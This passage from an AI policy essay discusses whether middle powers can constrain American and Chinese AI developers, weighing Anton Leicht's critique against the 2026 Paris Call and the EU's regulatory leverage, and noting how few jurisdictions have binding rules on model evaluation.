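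The argument that the five leavers used does carry over. If willing countries accept burdensome limits and their rivals do not, the limits become harder to defend as the rivalry gets worse. AI companies already say this about each other, and governments say it about China. A declaration that imposes no burden on its signatories avoids the problem, but it can influence outsiders only through persuasion.

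### Leicht's criticism

"Middle power" is a loose term. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) uses it for any internationally influential country other than the United States and China. It argues that Britain should make "coalitions of the willing" an overarching goal. Mark Carney had made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026, urging countries to form a separate coalition for each issue with partners who share enough common ground (quoted in Hague, 2026).

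In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay from early 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI safety advocates are mistaken to use middle powers as a way to change what American and Chinese developers do. He thinks this doesn't work. The EU's AI Act was the strongest attempt, but Europe has repeatedly delayed it, and any company that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. Rules with effects abroad work best when few politicians notice them, and AI now attracts wide attention. Leicht was just as dismissive of an appeal at the UN for "red lines", which he thought most powerful decision-makers had never heard of.

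Leicht also believes the attempts do harm. They let American opponents portray safety as a European import. They require a middle power to use its limited influence on a global good instead of its own interests, which makes local advocates lose credibility. And they take talented people away from work that might succeed. He would rather those people strengthened defenses against misuse, since criminals may target rich countries whose governments are unprepared. He also wants them to plan for an economy in which AI moves income from local workers to American companies that their governments can't easily tax. In an interview published by Tom Reed, Leicht went further and proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

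Parts of Leicht's argument have held up well. Donald Trump rejected international control of AI the day after the Call for Control appeared, much as Leicht would have predicted, and no signatory used its market to pressure a developer. Falkner found a similar pattern in climate policy. When the EU tried to include foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme, the United States, China and India resisted.

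Other parts of Leicht's argument look weaker after the autumn of 2026. He expected advocates who pushed global causes to end up on the political margins, but the prime ministers of Norway, Canada and Britain took up this one themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic then signed a text that a middle power had sponsored, though perhaps only because it committed them to little. Still, his argument is mainly about forcing developers to change, and it applies less to a public warning, which a government can issue easily and without leverage. A government can also sign a warning while preparing its hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks.

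Economists and lawyers disagree about how much leverage remains, and Schwab and colleagues present both sides. One argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for strict markets, so European rules need not change anything elsewhere. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide. If that is right, a coalition that includes the EU has some power over American developers even without an American signature.

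But the middle powers have made little use of their authority at home. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings.

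The Paris Call's promise of strict compliance means little where a government has set no standards. Such a government could set some without waiting for Washington, Beijing or the G20, which would make its demands on foreign developers easier to take seriously.
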